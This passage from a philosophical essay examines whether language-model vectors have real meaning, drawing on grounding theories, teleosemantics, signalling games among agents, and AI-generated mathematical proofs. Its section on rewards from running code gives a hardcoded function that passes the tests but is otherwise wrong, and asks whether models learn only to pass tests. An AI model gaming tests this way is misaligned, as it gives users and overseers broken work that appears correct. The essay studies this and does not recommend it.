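Williams (2025) argues in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that a system must also exploit a correspondence for it to ground content. The system's processing must respond to the internal relations, and the match must help explain the system's success. Slight differences in colour between neurons might happen to match something outside the brain, but nothing in the brain responds to them. Distances between states in a frog's brain might match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but even if the brain used the distances between its states, the match with the asteroids would not explain how the frog catches flies.

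The Othello network does well on both conditions. The edits show that it responds to the encoded board, and the match with the real board explains why its predictions are legal. This rules out the asteroid interpretation but not the rotated-board one. A rotated board would explain the legal predictions equally well if the names of the moves rotated too. To say that a vector is about one corner rather than the opposite one, we need something else, such as how the program that generated the games used the tokens.

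If a language model's vectors for colour words match the similarities among colours, the main rival explanation is that they may only be matching the way people use those words. Williams discusses an experiment on capitals by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, in which adding a certain vector inside a model turned "Poland" into "Warsaw". The same vector often moved "China" towards "Beijing", though in 37% of cases it had no effect. The model seems to use a relation between countries and cities, but this could be either the relation between a country and its capital or a relation between names that often occur together.

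Williams proposes testing this with countries such as Australia, whose name probably appears with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra". Researchers could make the vectors match the real capitals more closely, then make them match the word patterns more closely, and see which change helps the model more. Chen, Gan and colleagues did part of this in 2023 when they pushed a model's vectors for cities away from the cities' true coordinates, and the model got worse at naming the right countries. But they did not test the word patterns. They also counted true answers as successes, although the models had been trained only to predict text.

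### The vector grounding problem

In 1990, Stevan Harnad used the example of learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone to ask how a computer's symbols could be about anything. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the same difficulty for models that compute with vectors, or lists of numbers, and ask how a vector could be about something in the world independently of how people interpret it.

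People often answer that a model needs "grounding", but they use this word in at least five senses:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the world | "Dog" and dogs |
| Sensorimotor | A word and perception or movement | "Dog" and the look of a dog |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Dog", "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' interpretations | Checking that both mean the same animal |
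| Epistemic | A word and stored information | "Dog" and a database of facts about dogs |

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the problem. The other kinds of grounding connect one representation with another, so they don't explain how the second one gets its content.

Cameras and robot bodies are therefore not enough to ground a model's states. In the SayCan system, a language model broke requests such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. Nobody trained the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so the robot's contact with apples did nothing to ground the model's states. Coelho Mollo and Millière also say that CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions, lacks referential grounding. This claim is more debatable, since a caption usually goes with a picture because of what the picture shows.

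Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that referential grounding requires a causal connection that carries information about the world. They think training text can supply this connection, much as other people's words connected Luke to Peano. The difficulty, according to Williams, is that people often write about things that are absent, past or imaginary, so the occurrence of a word is a poor guide to the presence of the thing.

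The other requirement is a history of selection or learning that gives a state a function, so that it can be wrong. This is teleosemantics with training in the place of evolution. But training a model to predict text seems to give it only the function of predicting text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that human-feedback training adds a function directed at the world. It works like this:

1. The model writes several answers to each prompt.
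2. People rank the answers by standards that usually include honesty.
3. A second network learns to predict the rankings.
4. The second network's scores serve as rewards in further training of the model.

If an answer's truth affects its ranking, truth helps shape the model. On this view, the model acquires the function of producing true statements, and it fails at that function when it produces a false one.

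More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that prediction alone might be enough in a game such as Othello. If a position allows five legal moves and a program picks one at random, the best possible prediction gives each legal move a probability of 1/5 and every other move 0. The network must learn which moves are legal to predict tokens well, so it may acquire the function of predicting legal moves, even though its training only compared tokens. It also couldn't have inherited content from human sentences, because the random games contained none. But people invented the rules and wrote the program that applied them.

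### One model rewarded for truth, another for likely text

Suppose that 60% of the relevant sentences in some training text give Australia's capital as Sydney and 40% give it as Canberra. One model learns only to predict this text. If *p* is the probability it gives to "Sydney", training reduces

loss = −0.6 log *p* − 0.4 log(1 − *p*)

The loss is lowest when 0.6/*p* = 0.4/(1 − *p*), so *p* = 0.6. A model that gives "Sydney" a probability of 60% therefore does its task perfectly.

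A second model gets a reward of 1 for answering "Canberra" and 0 for answering "Sydney", however common that mistake is in the training text. If the model answers "Sydney" with probability *p*, its average reward is 1 − *p*, which is highest when *p* = 0.

The same answer can also meet one standard and fail the other. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków but hardly anyone has heard yet. Both models still answer "Warsaw". The English sentence is false whichever model produces it, but the first model has succeeded at its task because "Warsaw" is still the likeliest word, while the second has failed. As with Dennett's coin detector, someone examining the models at that moment might not find the difference, which here lies in how people trained them.

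The phrase "rewarded for truth" in this example is imprecise, because raters can reward only what they believe to be true. If they all thought that Sydney was the capital of Australia, the second model would learn to say "Sydney". So its function might be to give true answers, or to give answers that raters accept. Similarly, a frog's state might be about flies, or about small dark moving things.

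Williams follows Nicholas Shea in asking which property explains why training preserved a behaviour. If raters check answers about capitals in an atlas, the truth of the answers explains most of their rankings, and it is reasonable to say that the model's function is to give true answers. If the question is too hard for them to check, they may rank a convincing falsehood as highly as the truth, and the argument that the model's function is to give true answers is much weaker.

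### Whose standard is it?

If people decide that true answers earn rewards, the standard may seem to be theirs and not the model's. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (Wu, 2026) discusses a demanding kind of representation, in which the system's own organisation, and not just an observer, must register an error as a failure. The model that answers "Warsaw" after the move to Kraków may contain nothing that registers a mistake.

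Cao and colleagues found that linear probes could detect from the Othello network's vectors whether a move had broken the rules, and which rule. They also tried a measure of how far the vectors changed from move to move, which needed no labelled examples of illegal moves. Given one illegal and one legal move, it scored the illegal one higher about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So illegal moves leave a trace in the network, but Cao and colleagues did not test whether the network uses it. Until someone does, we can treat the trace only as a sign of error that people can read.

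Wu's condition may also be too strict for simpler representations. A frog that snaps at a pellet might never register its mistake, yet many philosophers would say that its brain misrepresented the pellet as food.

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that models depend on people for their connection to the world. They say this does not matter, because the problem was whether the vectors have content apart from anyone's interpretation, not how they got it. In Adams's terms, the content would be causally but not semantically derived, like a belief a pupil got from her teacher. The comparison is limited, because the pupil can find other reasons to care about the truth and may end up correcting her teacher.

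Trainers set the standard when they decide to reward true answers, but they do not assign a meaning to any vector, and no rater knows which vector leads the model to write "Canberra". Unlike the content of a new numeral, the vector's content, if it has any, therefore does not come from a code that somebody set up. This makes the vector a better candidate for original content than anything in the model's words, though the case depends on a theory that lets training create content.

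### Rewards from running code

Developers also reward models for writing programs that work. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the larger of two numbers. The tests check that it returns 5 for the numbers 2 and 5, and 7 for the numbers 7 and 3. This program passes both:

```
def larger(a, b):
    return 5 if a == 2 else 7
```

It gives the wrong answer for nearly every other pair. The function of a model that earns rewards this way might be to write correct programs or only to pass tests. More tests narrow the gap between the two.

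People choose the tests, but running the program determines whether it passes, so a rater's mistaken belief about a particular answer no longer matters. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a similar case, in which Hill and colleagues trained a program in a simulated three-dimensional world. They gave it the text "This is a dax" when it looked at a certain object, then rewarded it for picking up the dax on request. Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that the program's state for "dax" refers to the object. By the same reasoning, a model that learns from running code could have states about files and variables, but these rewards would not help it to have states about Poland.

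### Grindrod's objection

Grindrod agrees that predicting text does not give a model functions directed at the world, but doubts that feedback training can provide them. Feedback training was a relatively minor addition to the training of the models under discussion. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already did better across a range of language tasks than earlier models that had received extra training for them. This impressive performance is why people ask whether models have meaningful states, so Grindrod finds it odd that a minor later step should decide the answer.

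Teleosemanticists can reply that a function does not depend on how much work went into producing it. Most of the work in making a key goes into the metal blank, but the last few cuts determine which lock it opens. Feathers probably kept animals warm before any animal used them to fly, and later selection gave them a new function. Feedback training could likewise give new functions to vectors that formed while the model was learning to predict text. Feedback training is also no longer so minor, because developers now train many models at length on tasks whose answers a program can check.

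But this reply covers only the vectors that the rewards helped to shape or preserve. If raters check a model's answers about capitals and never ask about medieval pottery, the rewards may not give content to the states it uses to answer questions about pottery. Grindrod's objection is therefore still a serious problem for the claim that a little feedback gives content to a whole model.

Grindrod also imagines a model trained on a sophisticated artificial language in which no word refers to anything. It would presumably predict the next word as well as a model trained on English, which is a good reason to think that successful prediction is not enough for content about the world. But the example doesn't show that the model's states would be about nothing at all. The Othello network received the moves as arbitrary numbers, yet its vectors came to match the board positions that produced them.

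### Swampman and a network nobody trained

Teleosemantics implies that the newly created Swampman, Donald Davidson's accidental copy of a person, has no thoughts, and it has a similar consequence for neural networks. If a random-number generator happened to produce every weight of the model rewarded for truth, the accidental model would give the same answers, probes would find the same structure in its vectors, and edits would have the same effects. But no training would have shaped it, so according to teleosemantics none of its states would be about Poland, and it would not be failing at anything if it wrongly answered "Warsaw".

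Ordinary copies of a trained model do not raise this problem. The original's training determined their weights, so they can share its functions.

Shea replies that Swampman could soon acquire content by learning. This helps less with the accidental model if its weights stay fixed, as those of most released models do, because it could then learn only within a conversation, for instance from examples in a prompt. Coelho Mollo and Millière count this as genuine learning, but its effects disappear when the conversation ends, and so would any content that depended on it.

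A teleosemanticist can accept all this. A mark in the mud that looks exactly like a footprint is not a footprint if no foot made it, and perhaps content depends on its history in the same way. But then content explains less than one might have hoped. If the accidental model gives the same answers without any content, the trained model's answers come from the structure and effects of its vectors, not from their content. The Othello experiments measured that structure and those effects. The training history explains why the model has vectors that work so well, and by what standard its answers can be wrong.

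## Programs that invent their own signals

The Othello network's training data contained no human sentences, but people had already decided which square each token stood for. In other experiments, programs start with meaningless signals and have to develop a shared use for them. If those signals come to mean something, the meaning cannot have come from a human vocabulary.

### Lewis's signalling game

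In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis described a simple signaling game. One player, the sender, sees whether the world is in state 1 or state 2 and sends signal A or signal B. The other player, the receiver, sees only the signal and chooses act 1 or act 2. Both players win if the act's number matches the state's. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, stress that the signals have no meaning at the start, because nothing connects A with either state.

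The sender can follow one of four fixed rules: A in state 1 and B in state 2, the reverse, always A, or always B. The receiver also has four. Of the 16 combinations, two always win and two always lose. The other twelve win half the time if the states are equally common. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) calls the two perfect combinations signalling systems:

| | Sent in state 1 | Sent in state 2 | Act after A | Act after B |
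|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | A | B | Act 1 | Act 2 |
| Second system | B | A | Act 2 | Act 1 |

In the first system, signal A carries the information that the world is in state 1, and in the second, that it is in state 2. Both systems win every round, so neither is better under the rules of the game.

Lewis was mainly interested in players who reason about what each other will do. The philosopher Brian Skyrms asked whether players who merely repeat what has worked could also arrive at a signalling system. These players don't need to know what the other is doing, or even that they are in a game.

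### Learning by adding balls to urns

Skyrms and his colleagues studied a learning rule that needs only urns and coloured balls. The sender has one urn for each state, containing a ball for each signal. The receiver has one urn for each signal, containing a ball for each act. Each player draws a ball at random from the relevant urn, sends the signal or performs the act it stands for, and puts it back. Each player then adds another ball of the same kind to that urn after a win, or leaves the urn unchanged after a loss.

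At first every choice has a probability of 1/2, and so does winning. Suppose that in the first round the world is in state 1, the sender draws A, and the receiver draws act 1. The sender's urn for state 1 now has two A balls and one B ball, so she will pick A in that state with probability 2/3. The receiver will answer A with act 1, also with probability 2/3. The players can win in state 1 by using either signal, and the receiver's urn for B has not changed, so their chance of winning the next time state 1 comes up is

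(2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 11/18, or about 0.61

The same win makes state 2 harder. The sender still picks A half the time in that state, but the receiver now answers A with act 2 only a third of the time:

(1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 1/2) = 5/12, or about 0.42

The average of the two is 37/72, just above one half. If the players next win in state 2 with signal B, their chance of winning becomes 5/9, or about 0.56, in both states. That is slightly lower than before in state 1, but higher in state 2 and on average.

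The signals start to carry information as soon as the players have won once. After the first win, the sender uses A two-thirds of the time in state 1 and half the time in state 2. Someone who knew this and saw A could raise the probability of state 1 from 1/2 to

(2/3) / (2/3 + 1/2) = 4/7

In a finished signalling system that probability would be 0 or 1. The receiver never calculates it, but the balls in its urns come to reflect it.

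*Learning to signal* (Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, 2009) proved that with two states, two signals and two acts, players who follow this rule approach perfect coordination in the long run. This was not obvious, because the players might have settled into a habit such as always sending A and always answering with act 1.

Hu and colleagues proved a weaker result for more states. The expected rate of winning still rises on average and settles, but possibly below 100%. With three states and three signals, for example, the sender might end up using A for both state 1 and state 2, and either B or C for state 3. The players then always win in state 3, but the receiver has to guess after A and is right only half the time, so they win two-thirds of the time overall. In this case A is ambiguous and B and C are synonyms, and Hu and colleagues remark that most ordinary languages also have both.

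### Two networks that pick out photographs

Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, had two neural networks play a game with photographs. The sender saw two pictures, one of them marked as the target, and sent a single symbol. The receiver used the symbol to pick the target from the same two pictures and was right 99–100% of the time. The symbols matched human categories such as weapons and mammals better than chance, so they seemed to work a little like words.

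This turned out to be misleading. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, repeated the experiment and then gave the trained networks random noise instead of pictures. The receiver still chose correctly 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Random noise contains no weapons or mammals, so the networks must have been comparing some low-level property of the two images.

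Both experiments also used a vision network that had learned from photographs labelled by people. Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021), in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, did without one. Their sender saw one photograph and sent one of 2,048 symbols, and their receiver had to find that photograph among 128. They trained both networks from scratch on 1.3 million pictures, without giving them the labels. In one version, the two networks saw identical copies of the target during training. In another, each saw a copy that a program had randomly cropped, recoloured or blurred. These are the success rates afterwards, when guessing would give 0.8%:

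| Copies of the target in training | New pictures, familiar categories | New categories | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 91.2% | 90.8% | 43.4% |
| Altered differently | 81.5% | 72.0% | 0.8% |

The networks trained on identical copies did better with photographs, but they could also communicate about noise, so their symbols probably represented low-level details. The networks trained on altered copies couldn't rely on such details, and they did no better than chance on noise.

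Dessì and colleagues then looked at random samples of the pictures that went with the most common symbols. One symbol went with birds on branches, another with dogs indoors, and another with things that glow in the dark. English has no single word for any of these, and they do not match the categories people had used to label the collection. The descriptions are only the researchers' best guesses from a few pictures. The noise test is firmer evidence, but it only shows what the symbols did not track.

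### Language-model agents that agree on a letter

Language models can play coordination games without further training. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested groups of 24 agents that all ran on the same model (*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). A program repeatedly paired two agents at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's choice. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent saw its last five rounds in its prompt but was not told that it belonged to a group.

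With each of the four models tested, the whole group came to use the same letter. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed, as did groups that could choose from all 26 letters. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that the models that reached agreement did so 2 to 28 times faster than the simple agents in the standard mathematical model of the game.

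When agents could use the whole alphabet, groups always settled on A, because individual agents strongly preferred it. But groups could also favour a letter that individual agents did not. When the only choices were Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in their first round and at least 56% of the time by their third. They responded differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M 85% of the time, but one that had played Q against M and then M against Q chose Q only 45% of the time.

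In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied much larger groups through simulation. They recorded how likely a model was to choose each of two words after every possible history, then simulated agents with those probabilities. Above a certain size, groups that reached agreement always agreed on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

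*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, October 2026) used the same method with up to 100,000 agents and varied which agents could meet. With probabilities taken from GPT-4o, "she" prevailed over "he" in every run with 100,000 agents when any agent could meet any other. When each agent could meet only four neighbours, "he" prevailed in every run. The agents were identical in the two cases, so the difference came from how they interacted. This is good evidence that a convention can arise between programs, but it leaves open whether the convention is about anything.

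### Agreeing on a label is not yet referring

In the original naming game, players agree on a name for an object. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) says the language-model version also uses a name "for the object", but the example prompt that Flint Ashery and colleagues published does not mention an object. In that prompt, the agent must pick an "action" from a list such as F and J. Agreeing on F is therefore like agreeing to drive on the left. Someone who drives on the right fails to coordinate with other drivers but doesn't say anything false. In Lewis's game, by contrast, a sender who has always used A for state 1 misleads the receiver about the world by sending it in state 2.

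The way a label spreads does not show whether it refers to anything. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) studied AI agents that made up their own usernames for a wiki, such as "Sector61ScoutJan12". A mathematical model in which newcomers mostly copy pieces of existing names, and occasionally invent one, closely reproduced how common the pieces were. The model attaches no meaning to the pieces, but it also fits changing fashions in human first names, which do refer to people.

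Two studies from July 2026 had language-model agents name things. In *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models* (Sendra-Arranz, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2026), groups of up to 20 agents saw computer-generated pictures of alien creatures, rocks and artefacts. In each round, one agent chose a picture and made up or reused a word for it. A second agent saw the same picture and gave its own word, and the round succeeded if the words matched. In one group of five agents with five pictures, the first success came in round 35 and the last failure in round 165. Twenty agents with ten pictures needed about 4,600 rounds on average to reach 95% agreement.

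The case that these words refer to something is stronger than it is for the letters, because each agent stores each word with particular pictures and could apply it to the wrong one. However, the second agent always sees the picture before it answers, so it never has to work out from a word which picture the first agent is naming.

In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) set that harder task. One agent saw four shapes, such as a small red circle and a large blue square, and was told which was the target. It could send only a short string of letters to a second agent, which had to pick the target from the same four shapes. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The most reliable pairs, whose members each kept a private notebook, averaged 87% in the last 50 of 200 rounds. Their strings worked like Lewis's signals, because the second agent used them to find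 a particular thing.

### Whether the meaning comes from the programs

Neither player in the urn game had a meaning for A beforehand, but that meaning doesn't originate entirely between them. People designed the game and decided that act 1 wins in state 1, so they set the standard by which a signal succeeds or fails, as people did for the models they rewarded for true answers.

This objection is right about the standard, but it does not explain why A goes with state 1. The designers' rules reward both signalling systems equally, and no designer had to think "A will stand for state 1". In Adams's terms, the designers helped cause A to have its content but did not supply it. They have more influence in the photograph game, where the decision to alter the copies apparently moved the symbols away from low-level details and towards things like birds, but nobody chose birds on branches as a symbol's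 meaning.

The networks in that game also may not count as two programs. Dessì and colleagues trained them together, passing corrections from the receiver back through the sender, so one could describe them as a single network with a narrow channel in the middle. The urn players don't have this problem because each changes only its own urns.

Another objection is that the signals mean something only because researchers interpret them. Researchers now have programs to help them do this, such as the one in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026), which searches agents' messages for patterns. But if interpreters decided what the symbols meant, the noise test could not have shown that an interpretation was wrong. And if everyone watching the urn game agreed to read A as "state 2", the receiver would still answer A with act 1.

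What the signals mean is still not entirely settled. A could mean "the world is in state 1" or "do act 1", and the players would behave the same way. The two players may even use the same signal differently. Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025), in *Successful Misunderstandings*, had programs take turns as sender and receiver in a version of the game where the sender never sees what the receiver does. If the first program sends A in state 1 and B in state 2, and the second does the opposite, they still win every round as long as each has learned to respond correctly to the other.

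Kondylidis and colleagues found that some pairs coordinated perfectly despite such mismatches, but could not then coordinate with a newcomer. Groups of three or more in which everyone played with everyone always developed a shared code. In a group of three, the third program has to respond correctly to both of the others, and it can do so only if they send the same signals for the same states. So the best case for meaning that belongs to a group, and not just to one direction of one channel, needs at least three members.

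The objection that language models have already learned from human text is harder to answer. Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg suggested that agents in the letter game might recognise the game from their training data and reproduce the published result. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer that the models mistook it for a two-player game. If every agent had kept to its first successful letter, as the models recommended when asked, different pairs would have stuck to different letters and the group would never have agreed. They also point out that a minority of agents programmed always to use another letter could get the whole group to switch to it, which would be surprising if the agents were reproducing a remembered result.

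This is a good reply to the charge that the agents were reciting a known result, but they still depend on human text, since their preferences among letters come from training. They depend on it more in the game with coloured shapes, where the prompt described the objects in English and included an instruction to develop consistent codes. One agent explained that its message "A B A" maps to "red_circle_small". Talebirad and colleagues acknowledge that such a code connects arbitrary signals to "an already structured meaning space". The agents invented the code, but its content may come from English, much as a spy's code word can get its meaning from the ordinary phrase it replaces. The made-up words for alien pictures are less directly tied to English, but the agents recognised those pictures with CLIP, which had learned from human captions.

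The urn players' signals therefore most clearly owe nothing to human language, but the players are also the least like thinkers. Two clerks could run the game by drawing balls according to a rulebook, without knowing what the states or acts were. If a signal's content depends on the information it carries or on what past success has preserved, A would still be about state 1. Searle would presumably reply that neither the clerks nor the urns understand A. Someone who agrees with him can accept the convergence proofs and every experimental result above and still deny that the signals mean anything to the programs that use them.

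## Machine proofs and chess ideas that no person had before

The urn players' signals did not come from human language, but they also carried no information that the experimenters didn't already have. In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they wrote the proofs in ordinary mathematical language. The knowledge was new to everyone, but whether any of the meaning was also new depends on which part of a proof one looks at.

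### How fast anyone can multiply matrices

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. The schoolbook way of multiplying two matrices with two rows and two columns takes eight multiplications, two for each of the four numbers in the answer. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. The advantage grows with the size of the matrices, because you can treat a large matrix as a two-by-two arrangement of smaller ones and use the same method to multiply those. Doubling the number of rows and columns then takes about seven times the work instead of eight. For matrices with *n* rows and columns, the work grows roughly as *n*^2.81, because 2^2.81 is about 7.

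*Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) defines the exponent of matrix multiplication as the lower limit of the powers of *n* that are enough steps to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices. By 2024, researchers had lowered the best known upper bound to about 2.371, according to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026). The exponent cannot be less than 2, because the answer contains *n*² numbers, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a proof that it is 9/4. Ignoring constant factors, multiplying two matrices with *n* = 10,000 would then take about a billion steps, compared with a trillion for the schoolbook method and 100 million if the exponent were 2.

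The result is new, but mathematicians had settled what "matrix", "multiply" and "exponent" mean long before, so the sentence stating it would have meant the same if a person had guessed it in 1990. In that respect the result resembles the output of the prime-testing program, although nobody wrote the method that produced this result.

### New ideas inside the proof

The proof also contains ideas that were not in the question. It concerns tensors, which are tables of numbers that can have more than two dimensions. Maier reports that the manuscript gives tensors a "price" and uses "sphere tensors". The price behaves like a distance between the places that share an index. Matrix multiplication has three places, and each pair shares one of its three indices, so one can draw it as a triangle.

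Zhou (2026), in *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors*, gives the arithmetic for the most important arrangement. The three places are the tips of a tripod whose arms all have length 1. Getting from one tip to another means going along two arms, so each pair of tips is 2 apart:

```
total distance between the tips:             2 + 2 + 2 = 6
price of one bit shared by all three tips:   8/3
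exponent:                                    6 ÷ 8/3 = 9/4
```

If such values obey certain rules for every tensor, no algorithm can have an exponent below this ratio. The choice of a tripod matters because Zhou's formula for flat space implies that a bit shared by the corners of any ordinary triangle has a value of half the triangle's perimeter. The ratio is then exactly 2, the already known lower limit.

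Most of the manuscript's 111 pages are about why the tripod's running times can be trusted. According to Maier, the proof starts from the assumption that a faster algorithm exists and shows that anyone who had it could keep shrinking a kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. A separate argument shows that these networks cannot become that small.

It is not obvious how much of this concept is new. In Zhou's version, a tensor's "price" is the logarithm of a number that Strassen's theory from the 1980s already assigned to it. The geometry, in which tensors have places that can form a tripod, is new and gives another way to think about that number.

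The names are less puzzling than "Marion Starlight", because mathematics has a clear public rule for new names. A definition fixes what a word means for the rest of the text, and readers apply it whatever the writer had in mind. "Sphere tensor" can therefore have a definite meaning even if the model that wrote it intended nothing. That meaning comes from older words and a human convention about definitions, although no person had thought to define that particular thing.

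### People rename the machine's ideas

Mathematicians had already worked through the first half of the result, OpenAI's proof from October that the exponent of matrix multiplication is at most 9/4. That proof shows that fast algorithms exist but does not construct one. In *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026), Rafael Pass generalised one of its lemmas into what he calls a "polynomial packing" and used it to construct an explicit method like Strassen's. Strassen's method multiplies 2-by-2 matrices with 7 products, so its exponent is the logarithm of 7 to base 2, about 2.81. Pass's method multiplies much larger *v*-by-*v* matrices with *r* products, and he can bring its exponent, the logarithm of *r* to base *v*, as close to 9/4 as he likes.

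Doğan and colleagues proved the same bound with a variant of "tensor value", an idea that Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd introduced in 1990. In *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) extended the bound to every number system of the relevant kind and proved that the October ingredients could not yield anything below 9/4. So people could restate the machine's argument in their own terms and understood it well enough to find its limits.

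Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, tried to identify the new devices in 38 of the 372 groups of problems in OpenAI's October release. An AI system read each proof and searched the literature for earlier versions of the proof's main ideas, so the verdicts are provisional. For the matrix proof, Xie found no precedent for the way the key inequality combines known ingredients, but found that the overall approach follows a template in Alman and Li (2026), which the manuscript does not cite. Across all 38 groups, Xie found many new devices but no new foundational theory.

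Readers also cannot assume that the model chose every name in such manuscripts. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's account of an earlier set of results. According to that account, the model found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model then translated the arguments into a form that a computer could check.

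### What a computer-checked proof settles

Lean is a language in which one can write definitions, theorems and proofs so precisely that a program can check every step. If the program accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the definitions. It does not follow that the definitions capture what their names suggest. Here is an invented example in Lean:

```
def IsPrime (n : Nat) : Prop := n % 2 = 0

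theorem six_is_prime : IsPrime 6 := rfl
```

The first line defines a "prime" as a number that leaves no remainder when divided by 2. The second states that 6 is prime and proves it correctly under that definition. Lean would accept the same proof if someone replaced `IsPrime` with `IsEven` or `IsPurple` throughout. Only a person who reads the definition and knows what "prime" means in English can see the mistake.

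The definitions that readers need to check for the matrix result are short. Maier describes a file in which programs can add, subtract and multiply, each operation counts as one unit, and the output must equal the matrix product exactly. The file's theorem states that the exponent is 9/4. For *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, Go Check Yourself (2026) independently rebuilt all 257,771 lines of the proof, and two separate checking programs accepted it.

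The file and the manuscript make slightly different claims. The manuscript also allows algorithms to divide. This hardly affects the exponent, because Strassen showed in 1973 that removing divisions does not change it over infinite number systems. But the manuscript also claims that for every *n* of at least 2, any method needs at least *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, and the Lean proof does not include that bound.

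The gap between a name and a definition can be much wider. One manuscript in the October release is about "universal computation" in fluids that obey the Navier–Stokes equations. According to Xie, the argument starts with a flow that performs the computation, then defines the force on the fluid as whatever makes that flow satisfy the equations. A reader who took the title to be about water with no outside force acting on it would misunderstand the theorem, even if a computer had carefully checked the proof.

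Lean's results do not depend on what readers think, so the number 9/4 would still follow from the definitions even if every mathematician disliked it. But Lean works only with the form of the symbols, as Searle does in his Chinese room thought experiment, and people still have to connect the formal theorem with the matrices that engineers multiply.

### A result that readers had to notice

The November proof contains a result about ordinary computer circuits, which consist of simple gates with two inputs each. It implies that a circuit for testing whether all the words in a list are different needs more than a fixed number of gates per bit of input. For lists with *n* bits in total, the number of gates must grow at least as fast as *n*(log *n*)^*η*, where *η* is a positive number that the proof does not calculate. Earlier results of this kind had shown only that the number of gates must grow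 at least in proportion to *n*.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, cites a New Scientist report that two computer scientists, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, spotted this after the paper came out and that nobody at OpenAI had noticed it. That may be too strong, since Go Check Yourself points out that the manuscript describes the step from its special networks to ordinary circuits in prose, though not in Lean. Zhou credits the circuit result to Daniel Weis, who wrote it up on 25 November, the day after the release.

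The result followed from the proof before anyone remarked on it, much as the row in the long multiplication stood for 2,429 before anyone read it as a whole. Weis, Zamir and Williams added the judgement that the result mattered. Zamir thinks that deciding which questions are important is a job for people, for now.

### Solving, understanding and credit

In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists made a similar distinction in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but said that solving problems is only a proxy for mathematicians' real goal, understanding. Zamir called the November paper "poorly written, long and obfuscated". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, is far more enthusiastic about the new proofs, but also thinks they might take years to understand.

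The medallists' point is about what people gain from a proof, and it does not imply that an obscure proof means less than a clear one. Pass's version of the October argument is easier to use than OpenAI's, but both prove the same theorem.

Mathematicians also disagree about who should get the credit. Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026) that thousands of mathematicians had signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. Anthropic lists its model Claude as an author. OpenAI signs as a company, and Faisal notes in *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication* (2026) that the November paper names only "OpenAI". OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that claiming human authorship for a proof that an AI system generated would misrepresent how it came about, but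 it takes responsibility for the proofs being correct.

Credit is easier to divide when people explain who did what. *The Asymptotic Rank of the Five-Cycle Tensor* (2026) states in its acknowledgments that the problem and original idea came from the human author, that GPT-6 Astra helped develop the proofs, and that Claude Opus 5.5 helped with the writing.

US copyright law requires a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld the refusal to register a picture because Stephen Thaler had named his machine as its only author. The decision does not imply that the picture depicts nothing. Copyright protects the way someone writes up a theorem, but not the theorem itself, and the law often treats an employer as the author of what its employees write. Legal authorship determines who owns a text and who is responsible for it. An anonymous note saying "The bridge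 is closed" is still true or false depending on whether the bridge is closed.

### Models that stop at a date

A model that proves a theorem may have found much of the proof in its training text, as Xie's comparison with Alman and Li suggests. One way to control for this is to train a model only on text from before a certain date and see whether it discovers something that people found later. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed stopping at 1911 and testing whether the model arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

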